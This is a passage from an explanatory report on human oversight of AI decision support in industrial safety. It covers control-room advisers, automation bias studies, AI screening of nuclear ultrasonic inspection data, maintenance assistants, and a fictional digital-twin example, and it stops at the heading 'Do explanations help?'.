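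Part of the gain in the easier scenarios probably came from earlier warning. The adviser detects that the nitrogen flow is too low for automatic mode, and can alert the operator before the pressure has fallen far enough to set off an alarm. Its instructions are also shorter than the written procedure. For low pressure, that procedure begins with two troubleshooting steps before the operator takes control (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*), while the adviser's instructions start with the action.

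An equally early alarm without a recommendation might have saved some of the same time. No group had one, so the experiment can't separate the value of the finding from the value of the recommendation.

### Did the work become easier?

The workload questionnaire gives little support for the claim in the paper's abstract that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload. Participants rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration after each scenario. The average rating did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59). Only frustration was lower with the adviser. If the adviser had no effect and the six ratings were independent, there would still be a chance of about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶) of finding at least one significant difference.

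Physiological measurements gave mixed results. The first analysis found a slightly lower heart rate with the adviser, a borderline significant difference. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, then adjusted for each person's measurements from before the faults began. The difference in heart rate was no longer close to significant (p = 0.15), and skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly either. However, people with the adviser had pupils about 5% to 9% smaller during critical alarms (p = 0.003).

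Pupils widen with mental effort, so the pupil measurements are the best evidence that the adviser made the work easier. But pupils also respond to light, and the adviser may have changed which part of the screens people looked at, and so how much light reached their eyes. The analysis appears to treat each person's three scenarios as if they came from three different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

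### Did people understand less?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues mention two earlier tests of advisers for nuclear operators. In both, operators worked faster and had a lower workload with the adviser, but neither test measured situation awareness. The formaldehyde experiment measured it in two ways.

After each scenario, participants rated the situation and their own attention on a standard questionnaire called SART. Its score is

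awareness = U − (D − S)

where U is how well they understood the situation, D is how much attention it demanded, and S is how much attention they had available. None of the ratings differed significantly between the groups.

Researchers also asked three questions during each scenario, using a method called SPAM, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. These scores were significantly lower with the adviser, which is the basis for the paper's warning that advice can reduce awareness. But according to *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, the two groups did not answer the same questions:

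| When | Without adviser | With adviser |
|---|---|---|
| On noticing the alarm | Which alarm needs checking first, and why? | What is the decision support system about? |
| While planning | Why is the alarm active, and what do you intend to do? | What was the suggestion, and was it clear what to do and why? |
| After acting | What will now change in the system, and why? | The same question |

The first two questions were about the plant for one group and about the software for the other. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that people with the adviser got their first question as early as the second minute, while many others got theirs around the sixth. The researchers who scored the answers would also have known which group each person was in.

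The overall drop in awareness is therefore hard to interpret, but the last question, which was the same for both groups, gives it some support. The score that seems to correspond to that question, which the paper calls "intervention", was also significantly lower with the adviser. People who had followed a recommendation were apparently less able to explain what it would do to the plant. This result is narrower than a general loss of awareness, but it matters because an operator who can't predict the effect of an action will be slow to notice that it hasn't worked.

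### Some people ignored the advice

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the lower scores came from participants relying too much on the adviser. The observations in *Lessons Learnt* complicate this explanation, because many participants preferred the written procedures. Some turned to the adviser only when they realised they did not have time to follow a procedure properly.

Others tried to follow both the adviser's short list and the full procedure. The two sometimes seemed to conflict, and people then tended to stop using the adviser. Several participants did not immediately notice the suggestion on the screen, and some who followed it skipped an important step. The spread in times is consistent with these differences. In the first scenario, times with the adviser averaged 107 seconds with a standard deviation of 131, so some people must have taken far longer than most.

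Poor design also affected what people did. At first there was no button for accepting a suggestion, and some participants became frustrated and went back to the procedure. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

The experiment therefore measured the effect of having an adviser available, which a plant would want to know before installing one. It provides less evidence about people who follow the advice. Lower awareness could come from trusting the adviser, dividing attention between two sets of instructions, or both.

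### Four kinds of support

The comparison was part of a larger experiment with 92 people in four groups. The larger experiment shows how the adviser compares with simpler improvements, but it apparently included the same participants, so it is not independent confirmation. One group had paper procedures and a list of alarms that all looked alike. Another had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority. The other two had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures, one with the adviser and one without.

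In 2025, Amazu and colleagues analysed the simulator's records for 87 of these people. When the main nitrogen supply failed, people with the adviser restored the pressure sooner and had less serious outcomes than people with only on-screen procedures. But the adviser did not significantly change the error rate for any of the three faults. A person made an error by failing to bring the tank's pressure back under control or, for the temperature fault, by letting the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm.

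The experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. With 21 people in each group and a 36% success rate without the adviser, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if at least about 77% of people succeeded with the adviser.

Amazu and colleagues also used two statistical models to estimate the chance of success. For the temperature fault, the models disagree about whether the adviser helped:

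| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, plain alarms | 22% | 31% |
| Paper procedures, coloured alarms | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures, coloured alarms | 36% | 43% |
| The same, with the adviser | 31% | 45% |

The Bayesian network treats the four kinds of support as separate categories. The logistic regression appears to treat them as steps on a scale from 1 to 4, which pushes its estimates to rise or fall steadily from one row to the next. It would have trouble showing that paper procedures with coloured alarms worked best, even if they did, so the small advantage it estimates for the adviser is weak evidence.

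Colouring the alarms was the only change that significantly reduced errors in the hardest scenario (p = 0.034). The comparison involved 31 tests, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. Still, colouring alarms is much cheaper than building an adviser, so a plant could try it first.

### Speed and success

The adviser's most obvious benefit was that people switched to manual control sooner. But this reaction time did not help predict errors in either of Amazu and colleagues' models. The strongest predictors were the number of alarms and which fault the person faced. A quick first action may not matter much if the operator then has to manage a difficult situation for another fifteen minutes.

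When the researchers added the questionnaires, people with higher SART scores made fewer errors, and people who reported a higher workload made more. The scores from the questions during the scenario did not help predict errors. Participants filled in SART after the scenario, and someone who has just seen the reactor overheat is likely to report having understood the situation poorly, so this result may not mean that SART is the better measure of awareness. The number of alarms has a similar problem, since failing to control a fault sets off more of them.

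### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why operators struggle with automation. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who is responsible for the hardest cases but gets little practice on the easy ones. When the automation fails, something unusual is probably happening, and the operator needs more skill than normal.

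Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over from software during a fault gets no such preparation. The operators at the air separation plant were in this position when they finally took control from the algorithm.

Another of Bainbridge's ironies applies to advice. If a plant uses a computer because it can weigh more information than a person can in the time available, the person cannot fully check its decisions. An operator can judge whether a nitrogen flow of 5.6 looks reasonable, but can't repeat ten minutes of forecasts for every possible action.

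*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites work by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy showing that automating a task turns it into a monitoring task for the operator, and people are poor at monitoring for long periods.

Reliable automation leads to complacency, which means checking a system less because it usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught most failures in both conditions. Complacency seems to depend on having other tasks, as control-room operators nearly always do.

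Checking less can even be a sensible response to experience. If a model is wrong in one of every 200 recommendations on average, an operator has a 61% chance of seeing no mistakes in the first 100. Each of those checks takes time and finds nothing, so the operator learns to spend the time on other work.

Complacency leads to automation bias when the operator stops looking at evidence that would contradict the software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways this happens, with people either overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it or acting on a wrong recommendation. The report finds that the bias persists with newer AI tools and that its size appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

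### The lumberjack effect

These mechanisms suggest that automation should help in routine work and do harm when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. Onnasch and colleagues tested it in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 studies. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness also fell, and people performed worse when the automation failed.

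The losses were most likely when automation selected actions as well as analysing information. The formaldehyde adviser does both, telling the operator what is wrong and what to do.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. Let w be the share of cases in which the advice is wrong, B the average benefit when it is right, and H the average extra harm when it is wrong. The adviser does more good than harm if

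(1 − w) × B > w × H

If the advice is wrong 1% of the time, it does net harm only when the harm from a wrong case is more than 99 times the benefit from a right one. A safety-critical plant may exceed that ratio, because the benefit may be a few minutes saved and the harm a destroyed tank. The formaldehyde experiment provides some information about the benefit but almost none about the harm, because none of its scenarios tested a recommendation that stayed wrong.

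Few of the 18 studies involved real operators doing complex work, so Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators performing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear simulator. They did not find the trade-off, as they report in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They had already been losing confidence in level-of-automation models. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*, presented a series of automation experiments going back to 1997. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they also question whether existing performance data are suitable for designing complex workplaces.

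Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation") that the experiment had not properly tested the idea. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between gains in routine work and losses after a failure. If more automation produces no clear gain, there is no reason to expect the matching loss.

A study can also miss a real effect if it has too few participants, and expert operators are hard to recruit. Even if every crew works both with and without the automation, a study needs about 34 crews to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect (half a standard deviation). The simulator result is a good reason not to assume the effect is the same size in a nuclear plant as in laboratory studies, but it is much weaker evidence that experienced operators are immune to it.

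### When the advice is wrong

The most direct way to test how people use a model's advice is to give them wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the US public with cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, on a task with AI advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

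The figures are shares of trials, so if they include trials in which the advice was correct, people accepted a larger share of the wrong recommendations than the figures suggest. The experiment also measured only one form of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. It did not measure how often people miss a problem because the software doesn't flag it, which may be the greater danger in a control room where an operator is watching hundreds of signals.

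The difference between cadets and the public suggests that training or selection matters, but licensed operators won't necessarily do better than cadets. Unlike cadets in a short experiment, operators know the plant and can often spot an implausible reading, but they also work with the same software for years, long enough to become complacent.

The formaldehyde experiment has the same limitation. Its participants had less than an hour of training, and each scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes. Students might trust the adviser too much because they lack experience, or too little because it is new to them. Many went back to the procedures, which suggests that too little trust was at least as common as too much. The participants also worked alone, whereas operators usually work in crews, where a colleague may question the advice or reinforce a mistake.

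### Experiments at Halden

Much of the research with licensed operators takes place at Halden in Norway, where the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) runs a nuclear control-room simulator. NEA's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project* reports that only one licensed crew took part in its studies in 2022 and only seven in 2023.

Halden's researchers are now studying what happens when automation misleads people. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, separates failures of the automatic system itself, such as a programming error or loss of power, from failures that arise from its connections with the rest of the plant. For example, a faulty sensor might make the system behave erratically, or the system might keep pursuing its usual goal after a pump fails and hide the failure by compensating for it. Skraaning also counts misleading operator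 support as a type of automation failure.

If an adviser stops working, operators will notice and can return to the procedures. If it gives a confident recommendation based on a faulty sensor, the advice looks the same as correct advice. This difference matters for testing an adviser. Skraaning describes plans for simulator experiments on the second kind of failure, with operators working one at a time at a small modular reactor.

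The draft programme in IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (2025) lists several related studies for October 2026. In one, operators lose an overview display, which can reveal how much they relied on it. Another repeats earlier work on control-room decisions, this time with computer-based procedures. Researchers from South Korea's nuclear research institute, KAERI, also planned to present a way of slowing operators down to keep them from relying too heavily on AI.

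Trials of how operators respond to wrong advice are hard to design, even with enough operators. If each of 20 operators received one wrong recommendation and none followed it, the true rate of following such advice could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Giving each operator many wrong recommendations would produce a more precise figure, but the operators would soon learn to distrust the adviser. The trial would then no longer measure how people behave with an adviser that is nearly always right.

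## How is the work divided in inspection and maintenance?

Inspection analysts and maintenance engineers usually have hours or weeks to check a finding, while a control-room operator may have only minutes. But if an analyst or engineer wrongly concludes that a component is sound, no alarm will signal the mistake, and the fault can keep growing for years.

In November 2018, staff at the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan found a leak in the reactor vessel's head. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) traces the leak to a tube crack that had grown over 12 years and was visible in the recorded inspection data. The analysts believed that cracks could not start on the inside of the tube, so they attributed the signal to the tube's shape. They also compared each inspection only with the most recent one, which hid the growth. At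 the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina, analysts missed a 0.26-inch flaw signal in 2012, and a review of the data found it the following year. Noise, cramped conditions and long shifts may have contributed. Neither plant had a second person review the data independently.

A missed crack can be expensive in non-nuclear plants too. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026), a non-profit that does research with power companies, describes a power-plant boiler that inspectors examined in spring 2025. A year later, inspectors found a 10-inch crack that was within a few thousandths of an inch of leaking. The longer shutdown cost about $750,000 a day in lost production for ten days.

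### Four miles of data

In a pressurised water reactor, 60 to 80 tubes pass through the vessel head, a thick steel lid, at points called penetrations. Cracks in these tubes led to the corrosion at Davis-Besse. During a refuelling shutdown, a motorised probe moves over the inside of each tube, sends ultrasound into the metal and records the echoes and their positions.

The usual method is time-of-flight diffraction. One part of the probe sends a pulse and another receives it. Some of the sound travels straight along the surface and arrives first, as the lateral wave. If there is a crack, its tip scatters some of the sound, which arrives later. For a tip midway between sender and receiver on a flat surface, the travel time is

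t = 2 × √(s² + d²) / c

where s is half the distance between sender and receiver, d is the depth of the tip and c is the speed of sound in the metal. As the probe passes over a crack, this time falls and rises again, which draws an arc in the image. A crack on the inner surface can also interrupt the lateral wave. Analysts look for both signs.

EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) compares the data for one reactor head to a four-mile stretch in which a suspicious signal may cover a quarter of an inch, or about one part in a million. Analysts work in shifts around the clock because the reactor can't restart until they finish. Reading the data for one penetration carefully takes about 90 minutes, so a head with 78 penetrations would take about 117 hours.

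The model that EPRI developed with the Finnish company Trueflaw looks for the same arcs and interruptions. Staff collect the data as usual and copy the file to a small computer at the plant, where the model marks suspicious regions and displays them on a web page. The certified analyst examines each marked region and decides whether it shows a crack, a harmless echo from the weld or something else. The analyst makes the final decision and is responsible for it. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* (non-destructive examination) takes the same position on inspection generally.

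### The field trials

In early 2022 a US power company let EPRI test the model during a scheduled inspection. The company's regular contractor did a conventional analysis, and EPRI's team analyzed the same data separately.

The team first tried the model on data from the previous shutdown. It flagged about 5% of the data, and the analysis took four hours. The analyst thought it would have taken nearly three days without the model. Many flags came from a harmless feature at the ends of the tubes, so the team retrained the model on three files that contained this feature. Retraining cut the flagged share to 2% without reducing detection on benchmark data.

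The retrained model then screened the new data from 78 penetrations. It reduced 4.4 miles of data to 463 feet, and the analysis took about four minutes per penetration. EPRI's team reached the same results as the contractor. Weld echoes and mechanical marks caused about 56% of the flags, and about 13% had no identifiable cause in the tube.

Czeszumska (2025), in *Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry*, a presentation for EPRI, compares 90 minutes of focused reading with two minutes using the model, a 45-fold difference. The trial suggests a smaller gain, because cutting three days (at most 72 hours) to four hours makes the work at most 18 times faster.

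The trial also provides little evidence of how often the model misses flaws. The model and the contractor would still have agreed if both had missed a crack, and a head in good condition has few flaws to miss. A better test used old data from a US plant where analysts had overlooked or misread flaws in several successive inspections. The model flagged 13% of the data, including every flawed region in each inspection. EPRI completed another field trial in 2023, and the share of data flagged in its trials averaged around 3%.

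### What a detection test can prove

No inspection method finds every flaw, and small ones are the hardest. The probability of detection (POD) is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. Engineers often describe it with a curve such as

POD(x) = 1 / (1 + (h/x)^k)

where x is the size of the flaw, h is the size that inspections find half the time, and k controls how quickly detection improves with size. Suppose an inspection finds half of all cracks 1 mm deep and 90% of those 2 mm deep. The curve then gives about 97% at 3 mm but only 10% at half a millimetre. A single detection rate therefore means little without the sizes of the flaws in the test.

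The probability of detection (POD) that a test can demonstrate also depends on the number of flaws tested. If an inspection finds all 29 flaws of one size, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its POD at that size is at least 90%. To show a POD of at least 99% with the same confidence, it would have to find all of 299 flaws.

The nuclear industry tests inspectors with performance demonstrations, which it introduced after inspections in the 1980s failed to reliably find cracks in the pipes of boiling water reactors. US regulators were close to forcing plants to shut down. In 1989 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published rules requiring inspectors, procedures and equipment to pass tests on mockups, which are copies of plant components with deliberate flaws in places the candidates don't know. EPRI runs the US programme, and EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear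 Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (2026) reports more than 700 mockups and 20,000 qualifications.

A new procedure has to detect every flaw in its test. For a procedure that uses the model, EPRI proposes that the examiners first check whether the model flagged every flaw. If it missed one, the procedure fails, because the analyst would never see that flaw. Otherwise, the analyst reviews the flagged regions and has to pass as well. In a rehearsal with more than five times the usual amount of test data, the model flagged every flaw. It flagged between 13% and 59% of the data, partly because mockups contain far more flaws than real heads do.

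Passing a qualification test shows that a flaw can be found, but not that a tired analyst will notice it. Analysts at Palisades and Shearon Harris missed flaws that the procedures there were qualified to reveal. A model does not tire, so in that respect its test result should be a better guide to its performance in the plant. The bigger doubt is whether real cracks look enough like those in its training and test data. The field data for training contained only cracks running along the tube, and developers artificially added cracks running around it.

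Qualification also freezes the model, so it always gives the same output for the same data. Any change invalidates the qualification. A plant that retrained its model on site, as EPRI's team did in 2022 to cut the flags from 5% to 2%, would therefore have to qualify it again. In the United States, the process for qualifying such models was still in development in January 2026, when it was a topic at an NRC meeting with the industry (*Public Meeting Schedule*, 2026).

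### Tests by the national laboratories

EPRI helped to create the model it tested, so independent evaluations are valuable. Two US national laboratories, Pacific Northwest (PNNL) and Oak Ridge (ORNL), have been doing these for the NRC. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) tested a Trueflaw model on the different task of finding cracks in welds that join pipes made of different metals.

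A senior inspector compared each of the model's indications with the known flaws. The model found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies that it found 37 of 40. Only 44% of its indications matched a real flaw, so it made roughly 47 false calls. The presentation also gives 44% as the probability of a false call, but its other figures imply that about 56% of the indications were false. A newer version found every flaw but made more false calls. Even finding all 40 flaws would show, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate for such flaws is at least about 93%.

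False calls do less harm in inspection and maintenance than in a control room, because an analyst has time to examine and reject them. Accepting many false calls therefore makes sense if it means fewer misses.

Oak Ridge's part of the study shows that a model can fail badly on material that differs from its training data. Researchers trained one on a steel plate with saw cuts and tested it on a pipe section with cracks caused by repeated heating and cooling. It classified all 128 flawed samples as sound, but its accuracy was still 73% because the other 352 samples were sound. On another pipe section, a model trained on the same plate found 262 of 270 flawed samples with no false calls. Adding copies of the training data with noise or shifted signals made detection much more reliable.

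The Oak Ridge models were research models, so their failures don't show that the commercial model would fail the same way. Neither laboratory's results cover the head penetrations. Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* lists the head-penetration models among those to evaluate next, and PNNL (2026) was still evaluating an AI screening tool in June. For now, the main independent check on the head model comes from Sweden.

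### Screen first or read twice

On 3 June 2025 the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden became the first to use AI in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, according to ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*. The plant's owner, Vattenfall, wanted the model to screen all the data before analysts saw any of it. A Swedish qualification body tested this approach on mockups from EPRI. The model flagged every flaw in the blind test, and every analyst who took the test with its help passed.

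The alternative is to have an analyst read everything and use the model as a second reader. The difference shows up in how misses combine. Let m be the chance that the model fails to flag a flaw, d the chance that an analyst wrongly dismisses a flagged flaw, and a the chance that an analyst reading all the data misses one. If the model screens first, the chance of missing a flaw is

m + (1 − m) × d

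If the analyst reads everything independently and then reviews the model's flags, it is

a × [m + (1 − m) × d]

because the analyst has to miss the flaw before the model's help matters. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that m is 2% and d is 3%. Out of 1,000 flaws, the number missed would be:

| | Tired analyst (a = 10%) | Fresh analyst (a = 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 100 | 40 |
| Model screens first | 49 | 49 |
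| Model as second reader | 5 | 2 |

Having the model screen the data first works better than relying on a tired analyst but worse than relying on a fresh one. Of the 49 flaws missed this way, the model never flagged 20, so even a skilled reviewer of the flags could not catch them. Formally, the model makes no decisions, but if nobody reads the other 98% of the data, that data is in effect accepted as sound based on the model's output alone.

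The second-reader figures are optimistic because some cracks are hard for both people and models to find. If the tired analyst missed half of the flaws that the model missed, the two together would miss about 13, not 5, which is still much better than 49. The analyst also has to finish reading before seeing the model's flags, or they will focus on the marked regions and the arrangement will turn into screening. Sanquist and Harrison recommend the same precaution for two human readers, and one of the inspection companies they studied already has two analysts work without seeing each other's results.

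Nobody has good figures for how often inspectors make errors, so Sanquist and Harrison look to radiology for comparison. A 1959 study found that experienced radiologists missed 30% of the abnormalities on chest X-rays. More recent estimates put the error rate at about 3.5% to 4% of all images. The second figure is much lower partly because it includes healthy patients, who have no abnormalities to miss.

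The case for screening is that analysts concentrate better on 463 feet of data than on four miles, and that the plant restarts sooner. If the model is used as a second reader instead, analysts still need the full 117 hours to read all the data. However, Czeszumska argues that a model can make it practical to add an independent review where there was none, because a second human reading would double the work, while reviewing the model's flags takes under three hours. Palisades and Shearon Harris had no such independent review.

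The analysts at Ringhals moved from one design to the other. At first they didn't trust the model and read all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it wasn't missing anything, and at the second shutdown they relied on it from the start. Several days of agreement is weak evidence if the heads contained few flaws. If there were only three, a model that misses 63% of flaws would still have a 5% chance of flagging them all. Stein (2026) points out in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that a system may report nothing only because of the limits of what it can detect.

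The blind test is better evidence than those few days, but mockups may be easier to pass than metal that has aged for decades. Until someone measures how often the model misses cracks in real inspections, second reading is the safer choice where the schedule allows it. A plant that prefers screening could still have analysts read everything at every third or fourth shutdown, so that a crack the model keeps missing doesn't go 12 years without anybody looking at it. At three plants in the United States, the owners use the model to check their contractors' inspection work, which is closer to second reading and doesn't require qualification.

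### Predicting remaining life

Inspection looks for damage that already exists, while maintenance engineers also have to judge how long a part will last. The simplest prediction extends a trend until it reaches a limit:

remaining life = (limit − present value) / rate of change

Suppose a pump's vibration is 4 mm per second and rising by 0.25 a month, and the limit is 7. At that rate, the pump has 12 months left. If the rate could be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.5, the pump could have between 6 and 20 months left. With the next planned shutdown nine months away, the pump can wait according to the central estimate, but it could also fail three months before the shutdown. The engineer needs the whole range to weigh the cost of an early repair against the harm from a failure.

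Once engineers replace a part, they can't tell whether the prediction about it was right, just as no one could check the tank's forecast pressure drop after the nitrogen flow was raised. If they replace a bearing after four years, the records show only that it lasted at least four, and a model that counts every replacement as a failure will underestimate how long later bearings will last.

Postponing an inspection based on a prediction needs much stronger evidence than bringing one forward, because reduced maintenance can do harm indirectly, as in the turbine example. US rules have traditionally prescribed periodic tests for safety-related pumps and valves in nuclear plants (NRC, 2026). A report for the NRC examines how continuous monitoring with sensors, machine learning and physical models could meet those rules for reactor coolant pumps. A plant may not skip a required test because of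 a predicted life unless the regulator accepts such an arrangement.

### Evidence for the maintenance engineer

An engineer can rarely explain a pump's vibration trend from the trend alone. They may also need past repairs, alarms and a list of ways the pump can fail, which are usually kept in separate systems. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that gathers this information. Ordinary software first turns meter readings into short descriptions such as "sustained rise", counts recurring problems in the work orders, and matches the work orders' wording to known failure mechanisms. A language model then writes an assessment and suggests actions, using only this evidence. Finally, the system applies fixed rules to check whether the model's overall rating fits the facts.

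The first step matters more than it may seem to. For a gauge such as a thermometer, the software scores each reading by its distance from the average:

z = (reading − average) / standard deviation

An extreme reading also shifts the average and raises the standard deviation used to score it. With ten readings, no value can score above about 2.85, so an alarm set at the common threshold of 3 would never go off. Many maintenance meters are read only once a month. The IBM system also looks for sudden jumps, which could catch extreme readings that the score misses.

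IBM evaluated the system on about 1,500 pieces of equipment at 14 sites. It produces an assessment in 15 to 30 seconds, while an engineer searching the separate systems by hand would take an estimated 20 to 30 minutes. When researchers gave the language model the raw records, 21.4% of its statements lacked support. With the prepared evidence and the same instructions, this fell to 0.3%.

That comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. Another language model judged each statement against the prepared evidence, so it could count a true statement from the raw records as unsupported if that evidence left it out. The measure also doesn't show whether the diagnosis was correct. With stricter instructions, the system's ratings agreed with the fixed rules 91% of the time, but nobody compared those ratings with what mechanics later found inside the machines.

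The system only advises and cannot start work itself. But it sorts equipment into "Normal", "Needs Attention" and "Not Enough Data", which narrows what engineers review. A machine wrongly rated "Normal" could therefore go unexamined, just as an unflagged crack could. Engineers overrode the ratings mainly because they had local knowledge or knew about planned changes in operation that weren't in the system.

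EPRI has been developing an assistant that leaves more of the diagnosis to the engineer. In Czeszumska's example, an air compressor begins to surge, and the assistant produces a table of possible causes, such as a blocked inlet filter or a cooling-water valve that isn't fully open. For each cause, the table gives a check and the manual pages the assistant relied on. The engineer then records in the table what supports or refutes each cause. A wrong suggestion leads to one unnecessary check, so the greater risk is that the table omits the actual cause.

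### Assistants that search documents

Nuclear engineers spend much of their time looking for procedures, regulations and reports of similar problems. In November 2024 Atomic Canyon announced a document assistant at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, which it described as the first generative AI installed at a US nuclear plant. In August 2026 it launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for plants across the country. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that EPRI and two other industry bodies chose Atomic Canyon through a competition and helped to develop NIVA.

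NIVA has two parts, one that answers questions from regulations, standards and technical reports, and another that searches accounts of past events by meaning as well as keyword. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), plants tried them for six months before the launch, including some run by Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. A third part, for troubleshooting, was still in development. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* report that AI had been offered to nearly all 94 US reactors during the year and accepted at most of them. These figures show how quickly the tools are spreading, but not how well they work or how often people use them.

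These assistants influence which documents an engineer reads, but they don't decide whether equipment is fit for service or change any procedure. If an answer cites the wrong regulation, the engineer can see the mistake by opening the source, but can't tell from the screen when the search has missed a report of the same valve failing at another plant. Finding no similar events is therefore only weak evidence that there were none, and for an important decision the engineer should search again another way or call someone who has worked on the valve.

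### Too few analysts

PNNL's researchers warn of a possible shortage of certified inspection analysts in the US nuclear industry. ORNL's *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* gives the falling number of qualified inspectors as a reason for the industry's interest in automation. If a plant can't find enough rested analysts to read four miles of data well, the realistic alternative to a model may be to rely on too few people, who will be tired. In that case, the 10% column in the table is more relevant than the 4% column.

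The same models could make the shortage worse by taking away practice on ordinary data, one of the ironies that Bainbridge described. At the 2022 trial's flag rate, an analyst who read only flagged data would have to review about 50 reactor heads to see as much data as in one full reading of a single head. EPRI responds that the flagged data contain the difficult signals, where human judgement is most useful. Reviewing flags may well give an analyst more practice per hour at classifying strange echoes, but it gives no practice at the separate skill of noticing a faint crack that the model has missed.

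Sanquist and Harrison recommend practice samples and simulators that tell trainees whether they were right. These could replace some of the lost experience, especially if they include cracks that a model failed to flag. Plants would also have to keep enough skilled people to read all the data without the model. A full reading of a 78-penetration head takes nearly ten 12-hour shifts. A plant that has cut its team to the size needed for three hours of flagged data may be unable to complete a full reading when the model is out of service or has lost its qualification.

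## How should a plant organise the step from finding to decision?

Suppose a chemical plant has a heat exchanger in which cooling water flows through 400 steel tubes and takes heat from a flammable liquid around them. The tubes are corroding, and a leak could let the liquid into the cooling water. A digital twin recommends running the exchanger for three more months, until the next planned shutdown. An integrity engineer has to accept, reject or defer that recommendation. This fictional example helps to show what each part of a plant's procedure changes.

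Six months ago inspectors measured some of the tubes, and the thinnest wall was 1.50 mm. The plant's limit is 1.20 mm. The twin estimates that the wall loses 0.025 mm a month, so at the shutdown, nine months after the measurement, it will be

1.50 − 9 × 0.025 = 1.275 mm

This is above the limit, so the twin recommends carrying on. An engineer who sees only "run for three more months" cannot judge whether that is sensible.

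### What the finding should include

| What the engineer needs | For this exchanger |
|---|---|
| The measurement behind the finding | 1.50 mm, six months ago, the thinnest of 40 tubes |
| Its uncertainty | A loss of 0.015 to 0.040 mm a month |
| Whether the plant is inside the validated range | No. Engineers tested the twin with up to 200 mg of chloride per litre of water, and the water now contains 260 |
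| The alternatives | Stop now, run at a lower temperature, or stop for two days to inspect |
| What would show the finding to be wrong | A test strip of the same steel losing more than 0.033 mm a month |

The uncertainty matters most, because if the wall thins by 0.040 mm a month, it will reach its limit in six weeks, halfway to the shutdown. If inspectors chose the 40 tubes at random, there is also a 90% chance that they didn't measure the thinnest tube in the exchanger.

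The last row gives the engineer a rate to check. The wall can lose 0.30 mm over nine months, or 0.033 mm a month. Technicians can measure the loss without the twin's sensors by weighing a steel strip that has been hanging in the water. The strip shows only average loss, and chloride tends to cause deep pits, so a high rate would refute the recommendation but a low rate would only partly support it. The plant should agree on what counts as a high rate before anyone weighs the strip. At the Macondo well, nobody had written down which pressures would count as a failed test, which made it easier to explain away a reading of 1,400 psi.

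Because the water is outside the validated range, the twin should probably show its measurements and withhold the recommendation. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal-finance decisions with an AI that advised either every time or only sometimes. The silences were random, so the advice was equally good in both groups. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI was sometimes silent than when it always advised, apparently because they found it tiring to weigh every recommendation against their own view, while people who considered themselves less expert tended to accept less.

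Those participants were not integrity engineers, but the result suggests that a twin can give no recommendation without losing experts' attention. The screen should show the reason, because an engineer could mistake a blank space for an all-clear.

### Do explanations help?

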